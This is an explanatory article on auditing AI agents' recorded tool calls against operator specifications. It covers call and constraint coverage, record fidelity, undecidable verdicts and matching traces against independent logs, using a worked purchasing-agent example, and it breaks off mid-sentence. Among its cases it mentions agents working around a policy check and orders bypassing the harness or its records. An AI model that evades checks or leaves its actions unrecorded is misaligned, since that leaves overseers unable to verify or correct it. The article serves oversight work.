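# Checking the recorded behaviour of AI agents: coverage, placement, response and attribution in audit traces

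## Tool calls, traces and what an audit compares

An audit trace is the ordered record of what an AI agent did during one run. After the run, auditors compare the trace with a specification, the list of rules the agent's operator wrote beforehand, to check whether the agent followed them. Agents now delete files, send messages and make payments, often with nobody watching, so the trace may be the only record of who bought what, under which rule and with whose permission.

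### Agents, tool calls and harnesses

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by describing software tools to it, such as a supplier search or an ordering system, and letting it ask to use them repeatedly until a task is finished. Each request is a tool call. Anthropic's documentation page *How tool use works* explains that the model emits a structured request, other code carries out the operation, and the model receives the result as further input. Because each request passes through ordinary software, that software can log it for an auditor to check.

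The software in between is the harness. It executes the tool calls, assembles the text that the model sees next, and writes the records. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating a model and a harness working together. The same holds for audits. If a required check never ran, the fault may well lie in the harness, and the model may have done nothing unusual.

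A record is the entry that the harness writes about one call, and a trace is the ordered set of records from one run. The simplest useful version comes from *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking traces against logical formulas, where a trace is a finite sequence of calls. Each call has a tool name, arguments (the values passed to the tool, such as an amount in euros), a result and a position in the sequence. An auditor can see from the positions which of two calls came first, but not how much time passed between them. The auditor can therefore check a rule like "look up the supplier before ordering", but not one like "spend no more than €500 in 24 hours".

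Only consequential calls matter to an audit. These are calls whose effects matter to some rule, so the harness should record them. The trace is evidence of what happened in the world, but it may not match it. In an example from Anthropic's guide, a flight-booking agent's trace ends with a message that the flight is booked, but the airline's database shows whether a reservation exists.

### Accountability, auditability, auditing and monitoring

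Suppose a company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day the recipient complains that the email disclosed something it should not have. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses this scenario to distinguish three terms that people often confuse. Accountability is the goal, which is that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and assign responsibility if it did not. A system has auditability if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this. Auditing is the process of reconstructing the system's behaviour, checking it against the policy and assigning responsibility.

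Nian and colleagues' central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable. This follows almost directly from these definitions, since a verdict has to rest on evidence. They also make an empirical claim, which is more open to dispute, that the logs of most deployed agent systems would not be enough to answer the questions about the email with confidence, because they often omit retries, approvals and handovers between agents.

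They also allow three verdicts: a run can comply with a rule, violate it, or be undecidable. An undecidable verdict means that the record lacks a field the auditor needs, so it is not evidence that the agent behaved well or badly.

Many companies already log their agents' tool calls for performance monitoring, but those logs may not contain what an audit needs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for monitoring software, requires the log entry for a tool execution to include the name of the operation and the type of error if there was one. It recommends including the tool's name and an identifier for the call. The arguments and the result are opt-in, with a warning that they may contain sensitive information, so a log entry for a €62,000 purchase could follow the conventions fully and still omit the amount. The list also has no field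 for the rules that somebody checked, for an approval, or for the authority behind the call.

That is a reasonable design for engineers who want to know which tool is slow or failing, and developers can add their own fields. (OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* are unfinished. They have since moved to a separate repository, and the details may change.) But an auditor who inherits such a log won't be able to answer many questions from it. Nian and colleagues criticise monitoring tools generally for the same reason. They discuss a survey of 17 such tools that defines detailed metadata for tracing an agent's steps but offers no mechanism for attributing responsibility or protecting the log against later changes.

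### The specification

In the notation of *AgentLTL*, the auditor must decide whether the trace $\tau$ satisfies the formula $\varphi$, written $\tau \models \varphi$. *VIGIL* (2026), a system for checking agents' behaviour against written requirements, poses the same problem but adds that neither the trace nor the requirements can be used as they are, because tool calls come in many shapes and requirements start out as ordinary prose that may use different names for the same things. *VIGIL* first extracts the facts of the run, along with the actions, argument names and values that occurred. It then translates the written requirements into that vocabulary and tests each resulting statement. It returns a verdict of safe, or of unsafe with the offending events attached.

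In *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a working paper on governing agents in regulated settings, the operator declares every rule in a fixed format before the agent runs, and that declaration determines the format of the trace. The rules and the trace therefore share a vocabulary. The drawback is that lawyers, engineers and managers have to agree in advance on how to express each obligation as a test that a machine can run, and have to keep those tests up to date.

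Besanson calls each declared rule a constraint and gives it five fields:

$$c = \langle \text{src}, \text{class}, \text{pred}, \text{verif}, \text{resp} \rangle$$

The source is where the rule comes from, such as a regulation, a contract or an internal policy. The class is hard, soft or escalation. An agent must never break a hard constraint, but it may break a soft one at a declared penalty. Under an escalation constraint, a person makes the decision. The predicate is the test, an expression over the state of affairs, the proposed action and the time. The verification field sets the enforcement point, which is where in the agent's loop the harness runs the test. This can be before, during or after the action. Referral to a person also counts as an enforcement point. The response is what must happen when the constraint is triggered, such as blocking the call, logging it or suspending it until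 somebody decides.

Besanson's conformance rules add a sixth item, the operating point, which is the threshold at which the test triggers. It matters most for tests that can err, because a stricter threshold blocks more legitimate actions and a looser one lets more violations through. If any of these items is missing, Besanson considers the constraint only "a comment".

Writing the test as an exact expression removes some of the ambiguity of prose. In Besanson's text, orders "above" €50,000 need approval, but the expression in the sample specification is "greater than or equal to 50,000", so an order for exactly €50,000 is covered only by the expression. Exact expressions can still be misread. In the same sample, the approval test is true when the constraint fires, while the spending test is true when the constraint is satisfied, so a checker that assumed one convention for both would get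 one of them backwards.

### The trace record and the four checks

On the other side of the comparison, Besanson gives the record of each call seven parts:

$$t = (s, a, s', r, o, E, \alpha)$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the state before and after the call, for example the budget and the supplier's file. The action $a$ is the tool call with its arguments, $o$ is what the agent observed as a result, and $r$ is the reward, a score on whatever objective the operator set for the agent. $E$ is the set of constraints for which the record contains an evaluation and its outcome. The last element, $\alpha$, concerns attribution and has a structure of its own:

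$$\alpha = \langle \mathbf{P}, \text{planner}, \text{executor}, \text{tool}, \text{auth}, C_{\text{eval}} \rangle$$

$\mathbf{P}$ is a chain that begins with the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the task is done, and continues through each agent that passed the task on. The chain together with its members' permissions is the authority chain. The authority field holds only the permissions that every member of the chain had at the time. The planner is the agent that chose the action, and the executor is the agent that issued the call; they can be the same agent. $C_{\text{eval}}$ lists the evaluated constraints again, with their outcomes.

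When one agent delegates work to another, the trace becomes a tree, with the sub-agent's records nested under the call that started it. Besanson requires the harness to keep those records in full. A summary such as "the agent decided to buy" would omit who chose, who acted and who had allowed it.

The format has no explicit field for the time of a call or of an approval, although some rules depend on both. The execution model in Nian and colleagues includes a timestamp for each step and a context field for things like the state of an approval. For each evaluated constraint, Besanson's sample trace schema also lists its identifier, its class, whether it fired and the response taken, but it omits the enforcement point where the evaluation happened, which one of Besanson's own checks needs. A working record would have to add the times and the enforcement point.

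Besanson's audit takes a specification and a trace and runs four checks on every record. Coverage holds if each constraint that applied to the call was recorded as evaluated, either at that point or by an agent higher up the chain, provided the record notes this. Placement holds if each evaluation was made at an enforcement point that suits the constraint's class. The response check compares what happened after a constraint fired with the response the specification declares. Attribution holds if the record contains a complete chain from the principal to the acting agent and everyone in that chain shares at least one permission.

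All four start from calls that have a record, so they do not test whether every consequential call has one. "Coverage" can refer to two different measures. Call coverage is the share of consequential calls that have any record. Constraint coverage, the subject of Besanson's check, concerns the rules evaluated within existing records.

Besanson states that the whole audit takes time $O(|T| \cdot |C|)$, so the work grows in proportion to the number of records multiplied by the number of constraints. This is because the checker tests each record in turn against the list of constraints. Besanson's simulated purchasing task has 1,000 orders and three constraints, so the checker examines 3,000 pairs in each pass over the constraints. The claim assumes that a single test takes bounded time. This clearly holds for a threshold on an order's amount but is less obvious for a 24-hour spending limit,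 where a naive checker would add up the previous day's orders again for every record. Besanson's sample specification avoids this by storing the running total in the record.

The audit also needs no access to the model or its prompts. Besanson implemented the checker as an ordinary Python function that reads two files and always gives the same result for the same files. An outside auditor could therefore run it without the developer's help and without relying on a second language model, whose output might change from one day to the next. A pass would establish that the trace matches the specification, which does not guarantee that the agent behaved well.

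### A purchasing agent

Besanson's sample specification describes an agent that handles purchase orders for a company. The agent can search a supplier register, send an order to an approver, and create an order in the purchasing system. Three of the specification's constraints are enough to show how the checks work and where problems arise.

| | Approval of large orders | Review of first-time suppliers | Spending cap |
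|---|---|---|---|
| Source | EU AI Act, Article 14, on human oversight | Procurement contract | Internal finance policy |
| Class | Escalation | Escalation | Soft |
| Test | Order of €50,000 or more | Supplier never seen before, or first seen less than 90 days ago | Spending over 24 hours, including this order, of at most €500,000; throttling starts at €475,000 |
| Enforcement point | Before the action | Before the action | After the action |
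| Response | Suspend and ask a procurement manager; deny after 10 minutes without an answer | Suspend and ask the supplier-governance team; deny after 4 hours without an answer | Slow down further orders |

Besanson classes the approval rule as an escalation constraint in the specification, as the table does, but treats it as a hard constraint in the simulation. After the rule fires, an auditor should expect a referral to a manager under the first classification and a refusal under the second. The example omits a fourth constraint from the full specification, a hard one that blocks orders from suppliers that have not passed identity checks or that appear on a sanctions list.

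Suppose an auditor receives this specification, the agent's trace and the purchasing system's own log from the IT department. Six cases come up.

- Case A: the agent looks up a supplier in the register. It buys nothing.
- Case B: the agent places an order for €62,000. The record contains a manager's approval, but the time on the approval is later than the time at which the order went out.
- Case C: the agent places an order for €12,000. The record does not contain the date on which the company first saw the supplier.
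- Case D: a sub-agent places an order for €30,000. The agent that called it held permission to read purchasing data and nothing more.
- Case E: the purchasing system's log contains an order for €48,000 that appears nowhere in the trace.
- Case F: the agent proposes an order for €80,000 and a manager denies it. Two orders for €40,000 each follow.

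## Does every consequential tool call have a record?

Besanson's four checks all start from a record, so none of them can find the €48,000 order in case E, which is in the purchasing system's log but not in the trace. An auditor has to look for missing records separately, and it makes sense to do this first, because a clean verdict on a month of purchasing depends on having a record of every call that month.

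### Call coverage

Nian and colleagues give a formula for call coverage, which they call the Action Coverage Rate. For a run $X$ and its audit record $\mathcal{L}$,

$$\mathrm{ACR}(X,\mathcal{L}) = \frac{|\{s_i \in \mathcal{S}_{\mathrm{rel}} : \widehat{F}(s_i;\mathcal{L}) \neq \emptyset\}|}{|\mathcal{S}_{\mathrm{rel}}|}$$

Here $\mathcal{S}_{\mathrm{rel}}$ is the set of steps in the run that matter to policy, and $\widehat{F}(s_i;\mathcal{L})$ is the set of fields about step $s_i$ that an auditor can recover from the record. The denominator counts all the relevant steps, and the numerator counts those with at least one recoverable field. Even a log line that gives only the time of an order counts as covering that order. Nian and colleagues use a second measure for fields missing from existing records.

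Suppose that in the six purchasing cases the agent did place the order in case E, but that call has no record and every other call does. Six orders went through, for €62,000, €12,000, €30,000, €48,000 and twice €40,000. Five of them have records, so the rate is 5/6, or 83%. Weighted by value, it would be €184,000 out of €232,000, or 79%. The formula gives every call the same weight, so the rate would still be 83% if the unrecorded order had been for €48.

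When a run contains no relevant steps, Nian and colleagues set the rate to 1 by convention. That is reasonable if the agent really took no such steps, but the auditor needs evidence from outside the trace to confirm this. The auditor needs such evidence for other runs too, because the denominator counts the steps that happened, while the trace contains only the steps that were recorded. An auditor who takes both the numerator and the denominator from the trace will always get 100%.

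### Why an empty trace passes

Under Besanson's definition, a trace corresponds to its specification if every record in the trace meets the four conditions. An empty trace passes because it has no records that could fail. A trace also passes if the only calls that broke a rule are the ones the harness failed to record. Constraint coverage can therefore be perfect when call coverage is zero.

Besanson ran the checker on traces from 50 simulated runs of 1,000 orders each, and it reported no discrepancies. This suggests that the simulated harness filled in its records properly. The result doesn't show whether every order had a record, because the checker used only the specification and the traces. Other trace-based evaluators have the same limitation. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026), for example, scores agents in ten categories using only the recorded trace, so no category can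 take into account a call that the logger missed.

Besanson claims only that an auditor can answer questions about recorded actions, and deals with unrecorded ones through a separate requirement called enforcement completeness. Every action the system can execute must pass through at least one enforcement point suited to its constraint class, whatever path it takes. The auditor verifies this by inspecting the dispatch graph, a map of the routes a call can take to a tool. For the purchasing agent, that means listing every program and credential that can create an order and confirming that each route passes through the harness's checks. A route around the checks violates the requirement even if every call that used it would have passed them. If the €48,000 order took such a route, the system was in violation, even though the order was too small to need approval.

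The idea is more than fifty years old. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, considered how to protect shared computers from hostile users who had legitimate access. It recommended building on the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, run every time, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Besanson's enforcement completeness corresponds to the requirement that it run every time.

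Anderson also explained that if the mechanism doesn't run for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus, so they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to test. One commercial operating system of the time didn't meet this requirement. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but mostly suspended that check while the supervisor program was working on the user's behalf, and the supervisor and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. The same reasoning applies to agents. If a nightly script can place orders without going through the harness, the auditor has to examine the script as well.

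Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called the principle complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They extended it beyond normal operation to initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. An agent's trace is also likely to have gaps at these stages, for example when a restarted system resends queued orders. They also pointed out that complete mediation requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of each request, which matters in case E.

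Both works are about permission rather than logging, but a component that every call must pass through is also a good place to record every call. A harness can still check a call without recording it. In Besanson's pseudocode, the loop appends a record only after the call has run, so a crash between the two steps would leave an order with no record. When a manager denies a request, the loop returns to planning before it reaches the line that appends the record. (Elsewhere in Besanson's text, every transition produces a record, so this may be a slip in the pseudocode.) In case F, a harness that followed the pseudocode literally would record the two €40,000 orders but omit the €80,000 one that the manager refused. Writing one entry before each attempt and another after it would fix both problems.

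An inspection of the routes also goes out of date. Agents can acquire new tools while in service, and each new tool or credential may add a route that nobody has inspected.

### What counts as consequential

The denominator leaves a lot of room for judgement, because Nian and colleagues let each deployment decide which steps are relevant. Their examples are tool invocations, external requests, file operations, database queries, approvals and delegations, which together make up nearly everything most agents do.

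The choice of which calls to count can change the result considerably. In the worked figure, 5 of 6 completed orders had records, or 83%. Adding the refused €80,000 request makes it 6 of 7, or 86%, and adding the supplier lookup from case A makes it 7 of 8, or 88%. If the agent had made 100 recorded lookups instead of one, the rate would be 106 of 107, or 99%, and the €48,000 order would still have no record. Harmless calls can therefore easily inflate a single percentage for the whole run. Reporting separate figures for orders, payments and lookups makes this harder, especially if the auditor fixes the categories before seeing the trace.

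Nian and colleagues define the set of consequential calls independently of any particular policies, which seems right. If the set included only the calls that current rules mention, a company could change its coverage by deleting a rule, without changing its logging. Companies also write new rules after something goes wrong, and by then it is too late to record the calls that the new rules concern.

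*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) uses a broader test, which starts with every action "capable of changing state or sending information out". The framework uses this test to choose which logged actions a language model should review, but it also works fairly well as a rule for what to log. The rule needs one addition for the purchasing agent, as the second case below shows.

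**One shell command can have many effects.** A shell is a program that runs text commands, and many agents have access to one. Suppose an agent makes a single call to run a script, and the script places ten orders. The call has a record, but that record may contain nothing about the individual orders. Under Nian and colleagues' formula, the ten orders are separate steps if the deployment counts them as relevant, and the record covers each one only if it preserves some field about it. An auditor can't always work out the effects from the instructions, either. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same request to an agent can expand into different system actions on each run. In one of the paper's tests, five interactions with a model produced 165 operating-system log entries.

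A second log at that level can fill in much of what the harness misses. *AgentSight* (2025) uses eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the operating system's core, to observe an agent's network traffic and system activity from outside its code. According to Bao and colleagues, though, it follows only the agent's own processes and their descendants. If the agent schedules an order for the next morning, AgentSight would miss it, because the operating system's scheduler places the order, perhaps long after the agent has stopped. *AgentLoupe* labels each file the agent writes and passes that label to any program that later opens or runs the file. This made three tasks take between 4.5% and 8% longer. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often the labels miss a link or create a false one, so their claim of complete coverage rests on two case studies.

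Looking up a supplier in the company's own register changes nothing and sends no data outside the company. If an outside credit agency runs the register, the agency learns from the query which supplier the company is considering, so the call is consequential even though it only reads. Some internal reads matter too. The rule on first-time suppliers depends on the date the company first saw the supplier, and the agent may get that date from the register. The log should therefore include any read that supplies a value used to test a constraint.

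A failed tool call can still matter to an audit. A rejected order doesn't affect spending, but an error message doesn't prove that the order was rejected. The connection can time out after the purchasing system creates the order but before the confirmation arrives. Failed attempts can also change how an auditor interprets a later success. Nian and colleagues describe an agent whose first email runs into a policy check. The agent then rewrites the email and gets a person's approval. An auditor who has only the final email can't tell whether the agent complied from the start or worked around the check.

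A retried order may produce one purchase or two, so the log needs both attempts and an identifier that links them. Some software libraries retry automatically, below the level at which the harness writes its records, so the harness has one record for two requests. Missing retries are hard to notice because the trace looks the same as if no retry had happened. Nian and colleagues see the same ambiguity in their measure for whole phases of a run, and suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase.

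**A call by a sub-agent.** In case D, the main agent makes a call that starts a sub-agent, and the sub-agent places an order for €30,000. A record of the main agent's call does not cover the order. The order is most likely to be missing from the audit trace when another company runs the sub-agent, because that company may hold the only record of it.

### Matching the trace against a second log

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) borrows a distinction from ISA 315, an international standard for financial auditing, between occurrence (the recorded events happened) and completeness (every event was recorded). To test both for an agent, Zhao requires the auditor to match the agent's log in both directions against an independent record. Relevant actions must not be able to bypass that record, and the agent must not write it.

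Zhao's example is an invented firm whose agent emails documents to people outside the firm. The agent keeps a log, as do the server that issues permissions and the mail gateway that every external email must pass through. For one email, the server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15. All three logs showed the same recipient and the same attachment fingerprint (a short code computed from the file). That settles the question for this email, but to support a claim about all of March, the auditor has to match every other delivery as well.

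The purchasing agent has close equivalents. The purchasing system logs the orders it creates, and a credential issuer logs the temporary permissions that let the agent place them. An auditor who lines up the three logs may find these patterns:

| Agent's trace | Issuer's log | Purchasing system's log | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Present | The call has a record; compare supplier and amount |
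| Present | Present | Absent | The order failed, is still pending, or never reached the system |
| Absent | Present | Present | The agent's record is missing |
| Absent | Absent | Present | A person placed the order, or the agent used another credential |
| Absent | Absent | Absent | No order, or an order outside all three logs |

The issuer's log is the weaker of the two outside sources because it contains permissions rather than actions, and one permission may cover several orders. Matching works much better when all the logs share an identifier for each call. Without one, the auditor has to match on supplier, amount and time. If one of the two €40,000 orders in case F had no record, the auditor could tell that a record was missing but perhaps not which order lacked one.

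For case E, the auditor would first check whether the order belongs to a different run, or whether the two systems assign it to different days because their clocks use different time zones. The auditor would then check who placed it. If the purchasing system recorded a human buyer's login, the order doesn't belong in the denominator, and coverage of the agent's orders rises from 5 out of 6 to 5 out of 5. If it recorded the agent's credential, the trace is incomplete. If the agent and the staff share one account, the auditor can't tell from these logs who placed the order. Zhao's example has a similar gap, and Zhao recommends that the mail gateway record which client sent each message.

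If the credential was the agent's, the harness may have checked the order and lost the record, or the order may have bypassed the harness. A bypass would be worse because other orders could take the same route. At €48,000, the order didn't need approval for its size. The supplier's file would show whether it needed a first-time supplier review, and the governance team's records might show whether one took place.

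The missing record can also affect verdicts on other orders. Say the recorded orders over 24 hours add up to €440,000, which is below the €475,000 at which the harness should start slowing the agent down. The trace looks fine, but with the missing order the total is €488,000, and the harness should have slowed the orders that followed. An attentive auditor could spot the gap from the trace alone if the harness takes its running total from the purchasing system, because the total will jump by €48,000 between two records with no order to explain it. If the harness adds up its own records, there will be no jump.

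Under Zhao's rules for verdicts, one authenticated violation contradicts the claim that every order followed the policy, even if other records are missing. To support that claim, the auditor needs evidence that the records include every order and that each one complied. A company therefore can't pass its audit for March while case E is unresolved, though it can still fail.

Some calls will be absent from both logs. If the agent buys something on a supplier's website with a company card, the order may appear neither in the trace nor in the purchasing system. The bank statement would show it, so an auditor of spending should ask for that too. Payments are easier to check than many other actions because the other party usually keeps a record. A disclosure of confidential data may leave no record that the auditor can reach. Zhao therefore lists "no action bypassed every recorded path" among the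 things that matching cannot establish.

Saltzer and Schroeder described the same problem in computer security, where preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement. Proving that a system meets it means showing that its designers anticipated every threat. Inspecting the dispatch graph and matching logs each cover some of what the other misses, because inspection can find a route that no call has used yet, while matching can find a call that took a route nobody had thought of, if the call ended in a system with its own log.

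### Records lost to sampling and full buffers

A harness can also lose records by design, because monitoring systems often save storage by keeping only a sample of what they observe. If a harness keeps each record independently with probability $p$, the expected call coverage is $p$, and the probability that all $n$ consequential calls in a run have records is $p^n$. With $p = 0.99$ and 100 calls, that is about 37%. Sampling whole runs avoids partial traces, but if a system keeps one run in ten, there is a 90% chance that it discarded a run that somebody later complains about. A random sample is still useful for estimating how often an agent breaks a rule, but not for deciding whether a particular order broke one.

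Reviewing a sample of complete logs is much safer. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* uses rules that need little compute to select actions for a language model to examine, and keeps the full log in storage that the agents cannot access. If the rules select the wrong actions, someone can still review the rest.

Speed is a weak reason to record only a sample of tool calls. Nian and colleagues describe a layer that intercepts each call before it runs and records the tool, arguments, output, time and decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Storage costs and privacy are better reasons to record less, and a company that samples for those reasons could still record every order and payment.

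Records can be lost when a buffer, the temporary memory that holds them before the software writes them to disk, fills up. *AgentLoupe* has a 64 MiB buffer for captured network text and cuts off each captured piece at roughly 128 KiB. Bao and colleagues flag truncated text and lost bytes so that an auditor knows where something is missing. Without such flags, or a running number on each record, the auditor can't tell that anything was lost. The loss is also unlikely to be random, because buffers fill when an agent is busiest. For the purchasing agent, that is also when it is most likely to exceed the spending cap.

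Records can also disappear after the software has written them. In Zhao's example, a storage migration loses one hour of the permission server's log, so the verdict on one email becomes undecidable. Deliberate deletion raises separate questions about whether the record can be trusted.

### Measured coverage

No one seems to have published a measurement of call coverage in a deployed agent. Nian and colleagues define the rate, but they have not fully audited a deployed system and do not say how high the rate should be.

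Nian and colleagues report a scan of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, which produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. The scanner reads source code without running it, and 64% of the findings concern tools that accept unvalidated input from the model. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the findings do not measure auditability directly, but argue that projects with such basic defects are unlikely to produce trustworthy evidence. That may be true of the evidence in general, but we can infer very little about call coverage from the scan, because a project might log every call or none, whether or not the scanner finds security defects in it.

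The law doesn't set a figure either. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime but, as Zhao points out, doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

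## Does the record show that every applicable constraint was checked and met?

Once an auditor knows that a call has a record, they next check what the record contains. The harness may have skipped a constraint that applied to the call. Or it may have checked the constraint but left out the values needed to confirm the result, which is harder to notice.

### Listing the constraints that apply

Besanson's checker takes one record at a time and lists the constraints in the specification that apply to that call. It then compares this list with the constraints for which the record contains an evaluation, by this agent or by one higher up the chain. Writing $A_i$ for the first list and $E_i$ for the second, constraint coverage holds for call $i$ when

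$$A_i \setminus E_i = \varnothing$$

so that nothing on the first list is missing from the second. When a constraint is missing, the checker reports the call, the constraint and the condition that failed.

Drawing up the first list is harder than making the comparison. Besanson's five fields for a constraint don't include one for its scope, so it isn't obvious whether the approval rule applies to an order for €12,000. If the rule applies only from €50,000, the harness has nothing to record. If it applies to every order, the harness should record that it ran the test and that the test did not fire. The second reading is safer, because the auditor can then draw up the list from the type of call alone. It also fits Besanson's advice to divide the constraints by class of action. Under the first reading, a record with no entry for the approval rule could mean that the order was too small or that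 the harness never ran the test.

Coverage is a fairly weak condition even when the list is right, because it requires the record to contain an evaluation, but not a correct one. Suppose the harness reads an out-of-date copy of the supplier register and treats a new supplier as an existing one. The record contains an evaluation of the first-time supplier rule, with the outcome "did not fire", and the order passes the coverage check. To catch the mistake, the auditor has to run the test again, which is possible only if the record includes the values that went into it.

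### Record fidelity

Nian and colleagues measure how much of each recorded call an auditor can reconstruct. They call this record fidelity:

$$\mathrm{RF}(X,\mathcal{L}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}_{\mathrm{cov}}|}\sum_{s_i \in \mathcal{S}_{\mathrm{cov}}}\frac{|F_{\mathrm{obs}}(s_i)\cap \widehat{F}(s_i;\mathcal{L})|}{|F_{\mathrm{obs}}(s_i)|}$$

$\mathcal{S}_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is the set of relevant steps that have any record. $F_{\mathrm{obs}}(s_i)$ is the smallest set of fields sufficient to reconstruct the step's effect on the outside world, and $\widehat{F}(s_i;\mathcal{L})$ is again the set of recoverable fields. The formula calculates the share of $F_{\mathrm{obs}}(s_i)$ recovered for each recorded step, then averages these shares.

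For a purchase order, the necessary fields might be the supplier, the amount, the time and the order number that the purchasing system returned. If five of six orders have records, and four of those records contain all four fields while the fifth contains only the time, record fidelity is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.25)/5, or 85%. If the harness had lost the fifth record, fidelity would have risen to 100%, but call coverage would have fallen from 83% to 67%. An auditor should therefore never read one figure without the other. Conversely, a log that has a line for every database query, but omits the query itself and the data it returned, has perfect call coverage and a fidelity close to zero.

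High fidelity doesn't guarantee that an auditor can check the constraints either. The fields in the formula describe what a call did, and a constraint may depend on something else. In case C, the record of the €12,000 order lacks the date the company first saw the supplier. The record can still score 100%, because nobody needs that date to reconstruct the purchase, but an auditor can't test the rule on first-time suppliers without it.

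### Comply, violate or undecidable

Nian and colleagues therefore use a separate measure, the share of rules for which an auditor can tell from the record whether the agent complied. They apply it to what they call structural policies, which a machine can check from recorded facts. An example is "This tool requires prior approval from the user". A ban on disclosing anything that could identify a customer is not a structural policy, because somebody has to interpret the text to check it.

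If the supplier's date is the only gap in the five recorded orders, and none of the other orders broke the supplier rule, the auditor can decide two of the three purchasing constraints, or 67%. Counting each order against each constraint, the auditor can decide 14 of 15 pairs, or 93%. Counting pairs is more useful for finding the gap, because counting constraints does not distinguish a rule that can't be decided for one order from a rule that can't be decided for any.

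Nian and colleagues' Proposition 1 covers the second kind of rule. Let $F_\pi$ be the fields that a rule $\pi$ requires, and let $\mathcal{S}_\pi$ be the steps whose records could supply them. For an approval rule, these steps include both the approval and the order. Under the proposition, if any required field is missing from the records of all these steps, the verdict is undecidable, written $\pi(\mathcal{L}) = \bot$.

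The proof is short. By definition, an auditor can decide the rule only if the relevant records, taken together, contain everything the rule needs:

$$\bigcup_{s \in \mathcal{S}_\pi} \widehat{F}(s;\mathcal{L}) \supseteq F_\pi$$

A field that appears in none of those records isn't in the combined set either, so the condition fails. If the record format has no place for that field, no record will contain it, and every rule that requires it is undecidable in every run, however many calls the harness records. For example, a format without times makes the 24-hour spending cap, the 90-day supplier rule and the 10-minute limit on a manager's answer undecidable.

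Nian and colleagues admit that this "is not a deep result", and it follows mostly from the definition. The proposition is reasonable if "required" means required to settle the particular case. The approval rule seems to require two fields, the amount and the approval. If the format has no field for approvals, a literal reading of the proposition makes the rule undecidable for an order of €12,000, although the amount alone shows that such an order needed no approval.

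An auditor should count undecidable verdicts as neither passes nor violations. If they counted as passes, a company could improve its results by recording less. The auditor should instead find that the company failed to keep an adequate record, and leave open whether the purchasing rule was met. Besanson's checker has no undecidable verdict and reports a missing evaluation as a discrepancy. That is right for checking whether the trace matches the specification, but it doesn't settle whether the order itself was allowed.

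### The €12,000 order

Suppose the record in case C contains the amount and a running total for the last 24 hours of €210,000, including this order. The auditor can then go through the constraints:

| Constraint | What the test needs | In the record? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of large orders | Amount | Yes, €12,000 | Comply; no approval needed |
| Review of first-time suppliers | Date the company first saw the supplier | No | Undecidable |
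| Spending cap | 24-hour total including this order | Yes, €210,000 | Comply |

The supplier rule has no minimum, so the order's small amount doesn't exempt it. If the record contains an evaluation of that rule with the outcome "did not fire", the order passes the coverage check, but this helps the auditor little because they have only the harness's result and no way to confirm it.

An empty date field is ambiguous. It could be empty because the supplier was new to the company and had no date, which should have triggered a review, or because the harness failed to copy a date that existed. A good format would use different values for "no such date" and "not recorded".

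The date may appear elsewhere in the trace. If the agent looked up the supplier before ordering and the harness kept the result, the lookup record supplies the missing field. This is consistent with Proposition 1, which requires the field to be absent from all the relevant records, not just the order record.

Failing that, the auditor can ask for the supplier register. Suppose the agent placed the order on 1 June. If the register gives 10 January as the date of first contact, 142 days had passed, so the rule did not fire and the order complied. If it gives 20 April, only 42 days had passed, and the harness should have suspended the order and asked the supplier-governance team. The auditor would then look for that referral. The auditor needs the date as it appeared in the register on 1 June, because somebody may have merged or corrected supplier files afterwards.

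If no other source has the date, the verdict stays undecidable. Nian and colleagues point out that later analysis cannot recover a field that is missing from every record and left no trace in any other surviving source. Adding the field to the format now would help only with future orders.

### Checking rules against incomplete logs

Computer scientists worked on this problem well before AI agents. In *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) wanted to check hospitals' logs against HIPAA, the US health-privacy rules. They treat a log as a function that assigns each basic fact the value true, false or unknown. A basic fact might be that one party sent a certain message to another.

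Their algorithm, called reduce, takes a log and a rule. It replaces each known fact in the rule with true or false, leaves each unknown fact in place, and simplifies. What remains is a residual rule, containing only the conditions that the log could not settle. For the purchasing agent's approval rule, the starting point would be

$$(\text{amount} < 50{,}000) \lor \text{approved}$$

For an order of €12,000, the first part is true, so the whole expression is true whether or not the log contains an approval. For an order of €62,000 with no information about approval, the first part is false and the residual rule is "approved". This handles the case that a literal reading of Proposition 1 gets wrong. In case C, the residual rule would be "the company first saw the supplier at least 90 days earlier, or the governance team reviewed it". That is more useful to an auditor than "undecidable" because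 it identifies the evidence to look for.

Garg and colleagues prove that the algorithm always stops, that the residual rule contains only facts whose value was unknown, and that this rule is equivalent to the original on any later, fuller version of the log. The auditor can therefore run the algorithm again on the residual rule, rather than the original, as evidence arrives.

Rules about "every message" or "every order" need special treatment because there is no limit to the messages or orders that could exist. Garg and colleagues restrict how rules can use such phrases so that their algorithm can find the finite number of relevant cases in the log. It checks those cases and keeps a copy of the rule for any others that a later log might add. The algorithm can confirm that every recorded order complied, but not that all orders did, unless something establishes that there were no others.

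They also distinguish four reasons why a fact may be unknown, and the purchasing agent could run into all of them:

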